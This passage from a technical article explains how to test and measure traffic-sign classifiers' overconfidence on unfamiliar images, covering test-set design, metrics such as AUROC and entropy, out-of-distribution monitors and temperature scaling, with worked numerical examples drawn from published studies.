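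In the example, the top group has 18 errors among 900 answers. If 9 of those errors were labelling mistakes, the true accuracy would be 0.99 and the group would show no overconfidence. Someone should therefore look at all 18 images before reporting the result. It also helps to check a sample of the confident answers counted as right, because correcting only the apparent errors can raise the measured accuracy but never lower it.

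## Choosing test images unlike the training data

Testing a classifier on known signs doesn't measure its confidence on other images, which are too varied for one set to represent. The choice of images can determine the result. *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* (2023) compared several methods for telling GTSRB signs from other images. One established method ranked a random sign as more familiar than a random handwritten digit 98% of the time, but only 62% of the time when the comparison was with small photographs of animals and vehicles.

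Many published tests use images that a sign classifier would rarely receive in practice. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, tested networks trained on GTSRB with eight sets that include room interiors, nature photographs and random noise, and plain softmax confidence already separated these from signs almost perfectly. *HALO* (2025) used photographs of textures to stand in for fog and other anomalies on the road. In a car, a detector sends the classifier only crops that look like signs. These would rarely include a room interior, so good results on room interiors are weak evidence of performance on the road.

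It is better to start from the images the car will encounter and build a separate test set for each kind. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) does this for image classifiers in general, with 79 test sets that separate new classes, noise, severe camera failures, changes in appearance and deliberate attacks. For traffic signs, it also matters whether the image has a right answer, because that determines how confident the classifier should be.

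### Known signs under worse conditions

A "30" sign blurred by rain still has the correct label "30", but the classifier may make more mistakes on such images. Its mean confidence should fall by as much as its accuracy. If accuracy drops from 98% in dry weather to 80% in heavy rain, mean confidence should drop to about 0.80. A classifier whose mean confidence stays at 0.95 has a signed gap of +0.15 in the rain, even if it is well calibrated in dry weather.

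The Fraunhofer researchers built such a set from GTSRB for *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers* by simulating nine defects: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. Because mixing these at random would produce combinations that hardly ever occur, they drew from 2.7 million realistic settings, which they had generated from historical German weather data and street locations in OpenStreetMap. All images in a track share one setting, except that motion blur and artificial backlight can change from frame to frame.

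Whether such images are out-of-distribution depends on the classifier's training data. The Fraunhofer team had also trained its network on images with each defect at low, medium and high intensity, so the training data already included rain. For *Online Black-Box Confidence Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Woitschek and Schneider (2022) trained their network on GTSRB without such alterations, then tested it on 500 synthetic images per class (21,500 in all) that simulate different environmental conditions. The same rainy crop can be out-of-distribution for one classifier but not for another, so a test report has to list the alterations the developers used in training.

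Meding and colleagues gradually increased the strength of six alterations, including rotation, motion blur and changes of hue. A graded series shows the point at which confidence stops following accuracy. At the strongest settings, nobody could recognize the sign, so the original class was no longer relevant. Meding and colleagues therefore also recorded the entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes. A classifier should have low confidence when, for example, a failed camera produces a completely black image.

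Some alterations change the correct label. An "ahead only" arrow turned 90 degrees clockwise points to the right, so "ahead only" is no longer the correct answer. Meding and colleagues attribute odd patterns in their rotation results to the symmetry of many signs.

Real footage is also available. Alibeigi and colleagues collected ZOD over two years in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather, by day, at twilight and at night. Mishra and colleagues recorded one video in rain and another on rural roads without street lighting.

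### Known signs in a new physical form

A classifier trained on German signs may have to classify a yellow Swedish speed limit sign, or a "30" in unusual lettering on a private road. The out-of-distribution video of Mishra and colleagues contains known signs in new forms like these. ZOD does too, because its images come from several European countries, which use different designs for the same rule.

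Confidence should match accuracy here, as it should in bad weather. If the classifier classifies only half of the yellow "50" signs correctly, its mean confidence on them should be near 0.5.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same class. Kirchheim and Ortmeier write that many people would intuitively regard a blue stop sign as out-of-distribution, because stop signs are typically red. A workable rule is to classify signs by their meaning for the driver, so a sign that imposes the same duty keeps its class whatever its colour. The evaluator should settle on the rule before running the classifier, to avoid the temptation to call a sign "unknown" when the classifier gets it wrong and "known" when it gets it right.

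### Sign classes absent from training

GTSRB contains the speed limits 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120, so a classifier trained on it has no class for a "40" sign. Woitschek and Schneider point out that a classifier should ideally have low confidence when none of its classes is correct. Reading a "40" as a "30" is especially dangerous because the driver would see a plausible but false limit.

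Researchers have built sets of absent classes in three ways.

Woitschek and Schneider took a Chinese traffic sign database and removed every image whose class also exists in GTSRB. The remaining images show real signs from classes absent from the network's training data. The method is quick, but the images come from different cameras and roads, and a car in Germany will not encounter most of these signs.

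Meding and colleagues trained on ZOD's listed classes and used its "NotListed" category as unknown signs. Known and unknown signs then come from the same dataset, which removes many accidental differences between them. But the category includes both signs that resemble few of the known classes, such as a large destination board covered in place names, and rare special signs that may have the same shape and border as a speed limit. The evaluator should report results for these two kinds of sign separately. Meding and colleagues also excluded every class with fewer than ten images from both training and evaluation. Signs from those classes could serve as another set of unknown signs.

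Test images can come from sign classes deliberately left out of training. *Co-domain Embedding using Deep Quadruplet Networks for Unseen Traffic Sign Recognition* (2017) trained on 22 GTSRB classes and held out the 21 with the fewest images. *Reconstruction guided Meta-learning for Few Shot Open Set Recognition* (2021) also divided GTSRB into 22 and 21 classes. Both papers were about recognising new signs from little data, but such a split can also test overconfidence. However, the network tested this way is not the one used in the car, which is trained on all 43 classes.

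How the evaluator divides the classes into known and unknown has a large effect on the results. In *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018) kept very similar classes of Chinese signs together, so that speed limits were either all known or all unknown. They trained on half of the classes, used a fifth as examples of unknown signs during training, and tested on the rest. With this split, a softmax-based method accepted 8.7% of the unseen signs at a threshold that kept 95% of the known ones. It accepted an average of 20.9% over ten random splits, which could separate a left-turn sign from its mirror image.

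Masana and colleagues consider the grouped split more natural, since developers would rarely teach a network only some of the speed limits. But GTSRB includes only some of them, so a classifier trained on it needs to be tested on both entirely new groups of signs and missing members of familiar groups.

### Objects that are not signs

The detector sometimes passes the classifier an image of an advertisement, a sticker on a lorry or a company logo. The classifier should then have low confidence, unless it has a class for such objects. The classifier of Mishra and colleagues has an "advertisement" class, so a billboard is not necessarily outside its classes. The evaluator therefore has to check the list of classes before choosing test images.

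Masana and colleagues cut random background patches from the central area of the street scenes in their dataset, because patches from the whole picture would contain too much sky and road. They expected unrelated images to be easier to reject than unseen signs, but in the grouped test the softmax-based method accepted 22.4% of the background patches, more than twice its rate for unseen signs. So evaluators cannot leave out background patches on the assumption that unseen signs are harder to reject.

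Random patches are still only a substitute for the sign-free images that the classifier will receive in the car. To collect those images in the proportions in which they occur, the evaluator can run the car's own detector on recorded drives and keep every box that contains no sign.

### Signs altered by people

People put stickers and graffiti on signs, and road workers cover signs or cross them out with tape. If a person can still read the sign, its class stays the same, and the classifier's confidence should match its accuracy. If the alteration hides the digit that distinguishes one speed limit from another, confidence should be low. A crossed-out limit is readable but no longer applies, so the evaluator has to decide in advance whether the classifier or another part of the system should handle it. Photographs of damaged and covered signs taken on ordinary drives are suitable test images.

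Deliberate attempts to mislead a classifier need a separate test. Woitschek and Schneider cite research in which patches or markings in a real scene fooled a network, even when the attacker had no access to its inner workings. An attacker looks for the alteration that works best, so the error rate under attack can't be estimated from the error rate on ordinary graffiti. *HALO* found that most of the detection methods it tested did well on unmodified images but failed on deliberately manipulated ones. Security specialists are best placed to carry out this part of the evaluation.

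### Faults in a test set and how to find them

If some test images belong to classes the classifier was trained on, the measured acceptance rate for unknown signs can be too high. Suppose a set of 1,000 "unknown" signs contains 50 from known classes. The classifier accepts 19 of the 950 unknown signs and, correctly, 49 of the 50 known ones. The measured acceptance rate is 6.8%, although the true rate for unknown signs is 2.0%. This overlap typically shows up as a group of confident answers that turn out to be right when someone looks at the images.

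Overlap in classes can also go unnoticed. In *The Effect of Covariate Shift and Network Training on Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mariani, Klomp and colleagues (2023) compared many networks trained on small photographs. Networks that were better at flagging images of new classes as foreign were also better at flagging images of known classes from another dataset. Mariani and colleagues conclude that the detection methods rely mostly on differences in the images and largely ignore the class. Low confidence on a foreign set therefore does not prove that its classes are new, and the evaluator should compare the lists of classes.

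**Differences in size, cropping or processing.** In GTSRB, the sign fills most of the image, as *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) notes. If the images of unknown signs have wide margins, the margins alone may lower confidence. Resizing can have a similar effect. Mariani and colleagues shrank the same photographs in several ways, one of which left visible noise. Detection scores were higher on the noisy images, much higher for a method that uses the network's internal features and less so for softmax confidence. The sets that Kirchheim and Ortmeier used include resized versions of the same two photograph collections, so their high scores may partly depend on the resizing method.

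Sign size also affects tests on real video. The average sign covers about 5,500 pixels (74 × 74) in Mishra and colleagues' out-of-distribution video and about 13,200 pixels (115 × 115) in their video of dense traffic. Some of the difference in accuracy between the two videos may come from the signs' distance from the camera alone.

The images that Woitschek and Schneider removed from the Chinese set would make a good control group for measuring how much such differences matter, because they show known classes but were taken with the same cameras as the images of unknown classes. Suppose mean confidence is 0.98 on German signs, 0.75 on Chinese signs of known classes and 0.70 on Chinese signs of unknown classes. Then 0.23 of the drop comes from the cameras and the design of the signs, and only 0.05 from the classes being absent from the training data.

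Meding and colleagues fitted an entropy threshold on half of their sequences and tested it on the other half. No sequence was in both halves, but the unknown signs in both came from "NotListed", so the result may not carry over to advertisements or foreign signs. Ferreira and colleagues rule out using the test data to build or validate the monitor.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier also selected their detection rules with one kind of image, textures, and tested them on the eight other sets. In an additional experiment with photographs of faces, they selected the rules with a different set each time and excluded that set from the test. Rules selected with random noise did worse than no rules. An evaluator can look for the same weakness by choosing the threshold on one kind of image and testing it on another. If performance drops sharply, the threshold fits only the kind of image used to choose it.

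Synthetic weather can differ from real weather. For example, a GTSRB photograph taken in bright sun keeps its hard shadows when software adds rain. The Fraunhofer researchers believe that their findings carry over to natural images because their alterations are highly realistic, but their experiment did not test this. The evaluator can check for such effects by comparing the classifier's results on real and synthetic rain, using the same sign classes and similar crop sizes. If the classifier is 85% accurate on both but has a mean confidence of 0.86 on synthetic rain and 0.94 on real rain, a test on synthetic rain alone would miss most of the overconfidence.

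Real images can also be too easy. The Indian dataset that Mishra and colleagues used excludes frames with severe glare or motion blur. When they tested three existing systems on all frames of the source videos, detection scores were 20 to 30 percentage points lower than on the selected images.

### A test plan for a classifier trained on German signs

Assume that a developer has trained a classifier on GTSRB's 43 classes without weather alterations and wants to know where it is overconfident. The following sets cover the five kinds of image:

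| Set | Images | Confidence should be |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Unaltered GTSRB tracks kept out of training | Equal to accuracy |
| Worse conditions | The same tracks with the nine defects at three strengths; known classes from ZOD in real rain, snow and darkness | Falling with accuracy |
| New form | Known classes in the designs of other ZOD countries | Equal to accuracy |
| Missing speed limits | "40", "90", "110" and "130" | Low |
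| Other unknown signs | ZOD classes without a GTSRB counterpart; "NotListed" boards and special signs, reported separately | Low |
| Not signs | False boxes from the car's own detector on German roads | Low |
| Altered signs | Photographs of stickered, painted and partly covered signs | Equal to accuracy if readable, otherwise low |
| Tuning only | Chinese signs without the shared classes | Not part of the result |

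1. Before running the classifier, list every sign class in the sources and mark it as known, absent or doubtful. Leave out the doubtful ones.
2. Cut out all crops with the same margin and resize them with the same method. Compare sets only within similar ranges of original size, such as 20 to 40 and 40 to 80 pixels.
3. Add a control group of known classes from each foreign source. As a further check, retrain the network without one group of GTSRB classes and test it on that group, so that known and unknown signs come from the same dataset.
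4. Count physical signs, not images. If the classifier accepts none of 100 unknown signs, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 signs without a single acceptance.
5. Choose the threshold with the Chinese signs and a separate set of known German signs. Then fix it and run all the test sets once.

The results should be reported separately, because an average depends on the mixture of images. Suppose the classifier accepts 2% of objects that are not signs and 40% of speed limits missing from the training data. The plain average is 21%. If a long drive produces 500 crops of the objects and 20 of the missing limits, the classifier accepts 10 of the first and 8 of the second, or 3.5% of the total. Both averages hide the fact that the classifier would mistake two out of five crops of a "40" or a "130" for some other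 sign.

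## Measuring overconfidence on images unlike the training data

On images that show none of the classifier's classes, accuracy is always zero, so the metrics for known signs stop being useful. ECE equals the mean confidence regardless of the bins, and the Brier score becomes the mean squared confidence. The negative log-likelihood is undefined because it depends on the probability of the true class, for which the classifier has no output.

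The evaluator can still measure how high the confidence is on unknown images and how it compares with the confidence on known ones. As an example, take the 1,000 known-sign crops from the earlier hypothetical test and add 200 crops of signs from absent classes:

| Confidence | Known signs | Unknown signs | Unknown signs at or below this confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
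| 0.70 | 0 | 60 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 20 | 60% |
| 0.93 | 0 | 70 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 900 | 10 | 100% |

### How high the confidence is

The mean confidence on the 200 unknown signs is 0.75. Mean confidence is the simplest measure, but its minimum is 1/K for a classifier with K classes, so a mean of 0.40 is close to the minimum for three classes and far above it for 43.

The mean also doesn't show how many signs the car would accept. With a threshold of 0.90, a mean of 0.75 could come from 200 signs at 0.75, none of which would pass, or from 150 signs at 0.99 and 50 at 0.03, of which 150 would pass. The evaluator should therefore report the share of unknown signs at or above the threshold the car uses. In the example, 80 of the 200 signs reach 0.90, so the car accepts 40% of them.

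The last column of the table is the cumulative distribution of confidence, which gives the acceptance rate at every threshold. It therefore shows the effect of raising the threshold, which the acceptance rate at 0.90 alone does not. At 0.90 the cumulative distribution is 60%, so the car accepts 40% of the unknown signs. At 0.95 it is 95%, so the car accepts only 5%. No known sign in the example has a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, so the higher threshold rejects most of the unknown signs accepted at 0.90 without rejecting any more known signs.

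### Entropy and ambiguous signs

Confidence uses only the largest probability, while entropy uses all of them:

H = −[p(1) ln p(1) + … + p(K) ln p(K)]

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. With K classes, its maximum is ln K (3.76 for 43 classes), which it reaches when all classes have the same probability. For a crop labelled "30" with a confidence of 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 if the other 0.4 goes entirely to "80". It is 2.17 if the 0.4 is spread evenly over the other 42 classes, and only this second output suggests an image that resembles no particular sign.

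However, a known sign can also have high entropy. The classifier may give a distant speed limit sign 0.5 for "30" and 0.5 for "80", and an unfamiliar warning sign 0.5 for each of two known warnings. Both signs have an entropy of 0.69, so a threshold that rejects the unfamiliar sign also rejects the distant one, even though the classifier could read it once the car is closer. A test whose known signs are all large and sharp would not reveal this problem, so the known signs should include small and blurred crops.

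Using several networks can help separate the two cases. To measure how much the networks disagree, the evaluator computes the mutual information, which is the entropy of their averaged probabilities minus the average of their individual entropies. If two networks both assign 0.5 to "30" and 0.5 to "80", the mutual information is 0, which points to an ambiguous image. If one is certain of "30" and the other of "80", the averaged probabilities are still 0.5 and 0.5, but the individual entropies are 0, so the mutual information is 0.69.

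### Comparing unknown signs with known ones

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen known sign gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting as half. In the example, a known sign at 0.99 ranks above 190 of the 200 unknown signs and ties with 10, which gives 0.975. Known signs at 0.80 rank above half of the unknown signs, and those at 0.50 above a fifth. Weighted by the number of known signs at each level, the result is

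AUROC = 0.90 × 0.975 + 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.92

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation, so 0.92 looks good even though the car accepts 40% of the unknown signs.

The gap between the two can be much larger, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If a classifier gives every known sign a confidence of at least 0.99 and every unknown sign one between 0.95 and 0.98, all the known signs rank above all the unknown ones. AUROC is then a perfect 1.0, but a car with a threshold of 0.90 accepts every unknown sign.

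A threshold of 0.985 would separate the two groups completely, and AUROC is a fair measure of what such a well-chosen threshold could achieve. But the margin in this example is tiny. If fog lowers the confidence on known signs to 0.97, the car must either reject them or accept unknown signs too.

AUROC can also be low even when a confidence threshold rejects every unknown sign. If every unknown sign scores 0.50, while 60% of the known signs score 0.99 and the rest, all badly blurred, score 0.40, AUROC is only 0.60. Yet no unknown sign passes a threshold of 0.90.

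Another common metric is the percentage of unknown signs that the car accepts when the threshold is set to accept at least 95% of known signs. In the example, the car accepts only 90% of known signs at a threshold of 0.99, so the threshold has to drop to 0.80. The car then accepts 100 of the 200 unknown signs, or 50%. This metric would be 0% in the imaginary case with the perfect AUROC, so it can mislead in the same way if the car uses a different threshold.

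The abbreviation for this metric, FPR95, has two meanings. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the share of known images that the system rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. In the example, the threshold must be above 0.93 to catch 190 of the 200 unknown signs, and it then rejects 100 of the 1,000 known signs. The classifier's FPR95 is therefore 10% under this definition and 50% under the other.

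| Question | Metric | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How confident is the classifier on unknown signs, on average? | Mean confidence | 0.75 |
| How many unknown signs does the car accept? | Share at or above the car's threshold | 40% at 0.90 |
| What would another threshold change? | Cumulative distribution | 5% accepted at 0.95 |
| How widely does the classifier spread its probability? | Entropy | Requires all class probabilities |
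| How well could some threshold separate known from unknown signs? | AUROC | 0.92 |
| How many unknown signs get through if the car has to accept 95% of known ones? | Share accepted at that threshold | 50% |

For overconfidence itself, the share above the car's own threshold matters most.

### Confidence on unfamiliar road objects

Some of the clearest published figures are for road objects other than traffic signs. In *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022) trained the image network Inception V3 to distinguish pedestrians, cars and cyclists, then tested it on objects from other classes, including trams, trucks, vans, trees and seated people. With three classes, the lowest possible softmax confidence is 0.333. The mean on these objects was 0.983 for camera images from KITTI, a German driving dataset, and 0.996 for images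 from Lyft's driving dataset.

Mean confidences this close to 1 also limit how many objects can have a low confidence. On KITTI, the confidences average 0.017 below 1. If more than 17% of the objects scored below 0.90, the average shortfall would exceed 0.017, so at least 83% had a confidence of 0.90 or more. By the same argument, at least 96% did on Lyft.

The KITTI network was even more confident on unfamiliar objects than on its mistakes with familiar ones, where its mean confidence was 0.853. The mix of objects partly explains this. Of the 4,786 unfamiliar objects in the KITTI test, 2,914 were vans, which look much like cars, and 222 were seated people, whom it is hardly dangerous to label as pedestrians. The result is weaker evidence about trees and lampposts, since the test included only 45 of them.

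Without retraining the network, Melotti and colleagues replaced softmax with a calculation that scores each class by how typical the logits are of it. The scores are based on how common each logit was among the training images. The calculation adds a small constant to every score, then divides by the sum. When the logits are unusual for all three classes, the constant outweighs the scores and each class gets a probability of about one third. With the better of their two versions, mean confidence on unfamiliar objects fell to 0.397 on KITTI and 0.375 on Lyft, with little loss of classification performance.

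These low values alone do not show that the new scores separate unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, because the constant also lowers the scores of familiar objects. A classifier that returned 0.4 for every image would do equally well on this measure and be useless. Mean confidence on unfamiliar images always needs to be compared with mean confidence on familiar ones, but the main results table gives no mean for correct answers.

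Nitsch and colleagues tested how well a network can separate images like its training data from OOD images. They trained one network on four KITTI classes and another on ten classes from nuScenes, a second driving dataset. The OOD images came from the ImageNet test set, a large collection of general photographs. On KITTI, they report a detection accuracy of 51.98% for softmax confidence after ordinary training and 89.61% for their own method. On nuScenes, the figures were 83.85% and 87.13%.

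The large improvement on KITTI is doubtful. Detection accuracy is the share of images that the best threshold sorts correctly into known and unknown, so it depends on how many of each the test contains. If 85% of the images are unknown, rejecting everything gives 85% accuracy. Three of the eight KITTI results are exactly 84.61%, which is probably the share of ImageNet images in that test. If so, the best threshold for plain softmax could not have scored below 84.61%, and the real improvement was about 5 points.

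The area under the precision-recall curve supports their method better. For known objects, it measures how well the system keeps unknown objects out as it accepts more known ones. It rose from 62.14% to 89.86% on KITTI and from 64.52% to 91.51% on nuScenes. Mutual information, which should in theory cope better with ambiguous images, scored below softmax confidence on this metric in all four comparisons. Nitsch and colleagues computed mutual information by running one network 100 times with randomly chosen parts switched off, so the result may differ for separately trained networks.

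One method trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when shown artificial images, then compares the logits for each new image with the average logits for the predicted class. The training alone did not always prevent overconfidence. A network trained this way still classified a Viennese horse-drawn carriage as a car with high softmax confidence, but the logit comparison rejected it.

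### How much the result changes with retraining

A measurement like this applies to one trained version of a network. Henriksson and colleagues trained four networks on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and saved a version of each network after every ten passes through the training data. They used softmax confidence and two other scores to test the saved versions on general photographs, images of house numbers and random noise.

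Versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point could differ in AUROC by as much as 10 points on the photographs and 20 on the house numbers. This happened even with softmax confidence, which has no settings, though poor settings might explain it for the other two scores. Nothing in the training results indicated which version would do better.

The results also depended on the kind of unknown image. In the most accurate version of the VGG16 network, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 89% on house numbers but only 33% on random noise. A value below 50% means the noise usually received higher confidence than photographs of known classes. The DenseNet-121 network reached 99% on the same kind of noise.

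Henriksson and colleagues also measured how many images a classifier can still accept when it has to filter out unknown ones. They mixed equal numbers of known and unknown images and raised the threshold until the accepted answers were as accurate as on known images alone. An ideal filter would accept 50% of the mixture, all of it known. DenseNet-121 with softmax confidence could accept only 38% when the unknown images were general photographs. Some of these photographs belonged to known classes, which made the task harder than it should have been.

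None of these images showed traffic signs, so the numbers do not apply to traffic sign recognition. But the instability is a good reason to repeat the OOD test after every retraining, even if accuracy has not changed, and to test several training runs before claiming that one type of network is less overconfident than another.

### Testing a supplier's closed system

A carmaker that buys a sign recognition unit may receive only the predicted class, without any probabilities. Woitschek and Schneider, who work for the car parts supplier ZF, developed a measure for this situation that they call neighbourhood confidence:

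1. Classify the image and note the class.
2. Make several copies. In each copy, move every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount, choosing the direction at random.
3. Classify the copies.
4. Compute the share of copies that get the same class as the original.

If the network still classifies five of seven altered copies of a "30" sign as "30", the neighbourhood confidence is 5/7, or 0.71. The idea is that small changes easily push an image across a nearby boundary between two classes, so an answer that stays the same despite them is more reliable. The carmaker needs no access to the network or its training data, but must be able to feed altered images into the unit.

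Woitschek and Schneider tested this with ResNet-18, a standard image network. It was 99.3% accurate on the official GTSRB test set and 92.9% accurate on their synthetic images of the same classes under different conditions. With ten copies and fairly weak noise, discarding answers with neighbourhood confidence below 0.4 raised accuracy on the synthetic images to about 95%. They do not plot how many correct answers this discarded.

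Ideally, Chinese signs from classes absent from GTSRB would all receive zero confidence. With the same weak noise and five or seven copies, about 40% of them did. With two copies, the only possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. About 60% of the signs scored 0 or 0.5, and the other 40% or so received full confidence because they kept their wrong class in both copies. Stronger noise lowered the scores. At the strength that Woitschek and Schneider prefer, the method did about as well as attribution-based confidence, a comparable measure that requires access to the network's internal calculations.

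The experiment did not measure softmax confidence on the Chinese signs, so it does not show how overconfident the network's own output was, or by how much neighbourhood confidence improved on it. It also used the same images to choose the number of copies and the noise strength and to make the final comparison, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

The seven copies they recommend give a coarse estimate. If an unknown sign would keep its wrong class in 90% of all possible noisy copies, the chance that all seven keep it is 0.9 to the power of 7, or 48%, so almost half of such signs would get a perfect score. More copies give a finer estimate but take longer. On the embedded computer that Mishra and colleagues used, classifying one crop takes about 20 milliseconds, so classifying the original and its seven copies one after another would take 160 milliseconds. Woitschek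 and Schneider suggest processing them together, which works only if the computer has enough memory. For a test on recorded images, the time hardly matters, and the evaluator can use hundreds of copies.

More noisy copies do not help when an unknown sign lies deep inside the region of a wrong class, because the noise then leaves the answer unchanged. Woitschek and Schneider saw this effect in a test with deliberate attacks. With the weakest noise, confidence first fell, then rose again as stronger attacks pushed the images further into the wrong class. Stronger noise prevented the rise but also lowered confidence on harmless images. Images very unlike the training data can also end up deep inside a class region.

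A variant of the method counts how many copies the classifier assigns to one class chosen in advance. Woitschek and Schneider suggest it for pedestrians, where a missed detection is especially serious. With signs, a carmaker could use it to measure how close a given image is to being misclassified as a "120" sign.

A neighbourhood confidence of 0.71 does not mean that 71% of answers with that score are correct. Before treating the scores as probabilities of being correct, the carmaker would have to compare them with actual accuracy, as with any other confidence measure.

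### Safety monitors with a fixed threshold

In a car, some component has to decide whether to accept each of the classifier's answers. Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors, programs that reject the classifier's answer when they flag an image as out-of-distribution. One test used GTSRB signs as known images and Belgian signs as unknown ones. The classifier was LeNet, a small network with a 1990s design.

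| Monitor | What it examines | German signs rejected | Belgian signs accepted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOOC | How well a second network can reconstruct the image | 50% | 49% | 0.01 |
| Outside-the-box | Values inside the classifier | 61% | 11% | 0.23 |
| ODIN | A modified softmax confidence | 99% | 0% | 0.03 |

The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every decision is right, about 0 for guessing and −1 if every decision is wrong. The best monitor, outside-the-box, rejected most of the Belgian signs, but most of the signs it rejected were German. The published rates imply that about 18% of the images were Belgian, so out of 1,000 images the monitor would correctly reject about 160 Belgian signs and wrongly reject about 500 German ones.

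Ferreira and colleagues also measured the monitors' effect on the whole system, since an alarm on a known sign is useful if it cancels a wrong answer. On known signs alone, the correlation between the classifier's answers and the true classes was 0.96 without a monitor. Adding a monitor reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.64, because the monitors cancelled far more right answers than wrong ones.

They conclude that the monitors were no more accurate than random ones. That conclusion depends on how the test treats signs that Germany and Belgium share, such as the stop sign. The test apparently counts every Belgian image as unknown, so a monitor would have lost points for accepting a Belgian stop sign, which the classifier could read correctly.

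The ODIN result also looks odd. ODIN divides the logits by 1,000, which makes the probabilities almost equal, so every confidence is close to 1/43, or 0.0233. Ferreira and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0237, the lowest value on the training images. That threshold should reject very few known signs, yet ODIN rejected 99% of them. The scores on the training and test images probably differed for some technical reason, so this result is poor evidence against confidence-based monitoring.

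Still, the benchmark shows that choosing a threshold is difficult, which AUROC does not measure. Henriksson and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 97% with ODIN on one combination of network and images, but AUROC is calculated over all possible thresholds. A car's threshold has to be set before the car encounters unknown signs, and here differences of a few ten-thousandths decided the outcome.

The results also varied greatly with how the images were altered. On GTSRB signs with simulated heavy snow, the reconstruction monitor separated altered from unaltered images with a correlation of 0.81. With heavy fog, the correlation was −0.28, which is worse than guessing.

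### Road video and newer models

The experiments above date from 2020 to 2022, and most use networks that were already several years old. More recent measurements on signs are scarce. Kirchheim and Ortmeier's 2025 tests on GTSRB found near-perfect separation, but separation depends only on how the images are ranked, so it does not show how high the confidence was.

The 2026 road tests by Mishra and colleagues are closer to real use and score detection and classification separately. The main detection score fell from 73.12% in dense city traffic to 59.44% on the video with unfamiliar signs. Classification precision, averaged over the classes, fell from 75.23% to 24.04%. The detector still found many of the unfamiliar signs, and most of the loss occurred in the classifier, which has to choose one of its 41 classes.

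The only evidence of how confident these errors were comes from example frames, so the frequency of confident errors is unknown. The 37.05% accuracy on this video does not measure the confidence of single answers, because it counts signs that the detector missed as errors and uses the labels after voting over several frames. Mishra and colleagues have released the annotated videos and their software, so others should be able to calculate how many unknown signs exceed the 0.60 threshold. The video with unfamiliar signs has 2,181 labelled sign images, although these show far fewer physical signs.

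For vision-language models, which process images and text together, there are hardly any published measurements of confidence on traffic signs. Mishra and colleagues included one such system in their comparison, LENS-Net, which builds on CLIP, a model trained to match images with descriptions. Its accuracy was 88.38% on selected images and 68.59% on continuous video. The comparison doesn't cover confidence, so it doesn't show whether the system gave its wrong answers a low confidence, which would make them harmless, or a dangerously high one such as 0.99.

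The metrics for ordinary classifiers also work for a CLIP-style classifier that chooses from a fixed list. Such a classifier typically compares the image with a description of each class and applies softmax to the similarities. If the list has no description of a "40" sign, the probabilities of the other classes still sum to 1. The developer can add a description such as "some other sign", and the evaluator then counts an unknown sign as accepted only if a real class reaches the threshold.

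The definition of an unknown sign is less clear for large vision-language models. A classifier trained only on GTSRB has never seen a "40", but a large vision-language model has probably seen many in its training data, so the "40" may be a familiar sign that is missing from the list of permitted answers. If the model is allowed to answer freely, it can read the sign correctly, and the evaluator can compare its confidence with its accuracy, as for any known sign.

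## Why networks are overconfident, and how well the corrections work

A classifier can be overconfident on known signs because training made its logits too large, and on unknown signs because nothing in its training required low confidence there. Dividing the logits by a suitable number largely corrects overconfidence on known signs but may not correct it on unknown ones. Tests of a correction should therefore measure the signed gap and ECE on known signs, and the mean confidence and acceptance rate on unknown ones.

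### Training keeps enlarging the logits

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the negative log-likelihood. This loss shrinks as the predicted probability of the true class approaches 1, but it never reaches zero. Guo and colleagues explain that even when a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can reduce the loss further by making the network more confident.

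Larger logits have this effect. In the earlier example, doubling the logits for "30", "80" and "stop" from 4, 2 and 0 to 8, 4 and 0 leaves the answer unchanged. Doubling cuts the loss from 0.143 to 0.018 if the crop is a training image of a "30", but raises it from 2.14 to 4.02 if the crop shows an "80". By this stage the network makes hardly any errors on its training images, so few such increases in loss keep the logits from growing. The network still makes errors on new images, and the larger logits make it more confident when it does.

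Guo and colleagues observed the effect in a 110-layer network trained on photographs of 100 kinds of object. After 250 passes through the training data, they reduced the training step size, and both the error rate and the negative log-likelihood on test images dropped. The negative log-likelihood then rose again, while the error rate fell further, from 29% to 27%. A developer who keeps the most accurate version of such a network will therefore get worse probabilities than an earlier version gave.

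Guo and colleagues also found that ECE rose as networks became deeper or wider. It was higher with batch normalization, a technique that keeps the values inside a network in a stable range during training, and with weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay kept improving calibration well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. They do not claim to have shown causes, but the weight decay result fits the explanation, since large weights produce large logits.

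### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling shrinks the logits again after training. The developer divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

With T = 2, the logits 8, 4 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.867. The network's weights don't change. To find T, the developer runs the trained network on the calibration set and chooses the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood there.

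Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 crops, all with logits of 8, 4 and 0. Of these, 867 really show a "30", 117 an "80" and 16 a stop sign.

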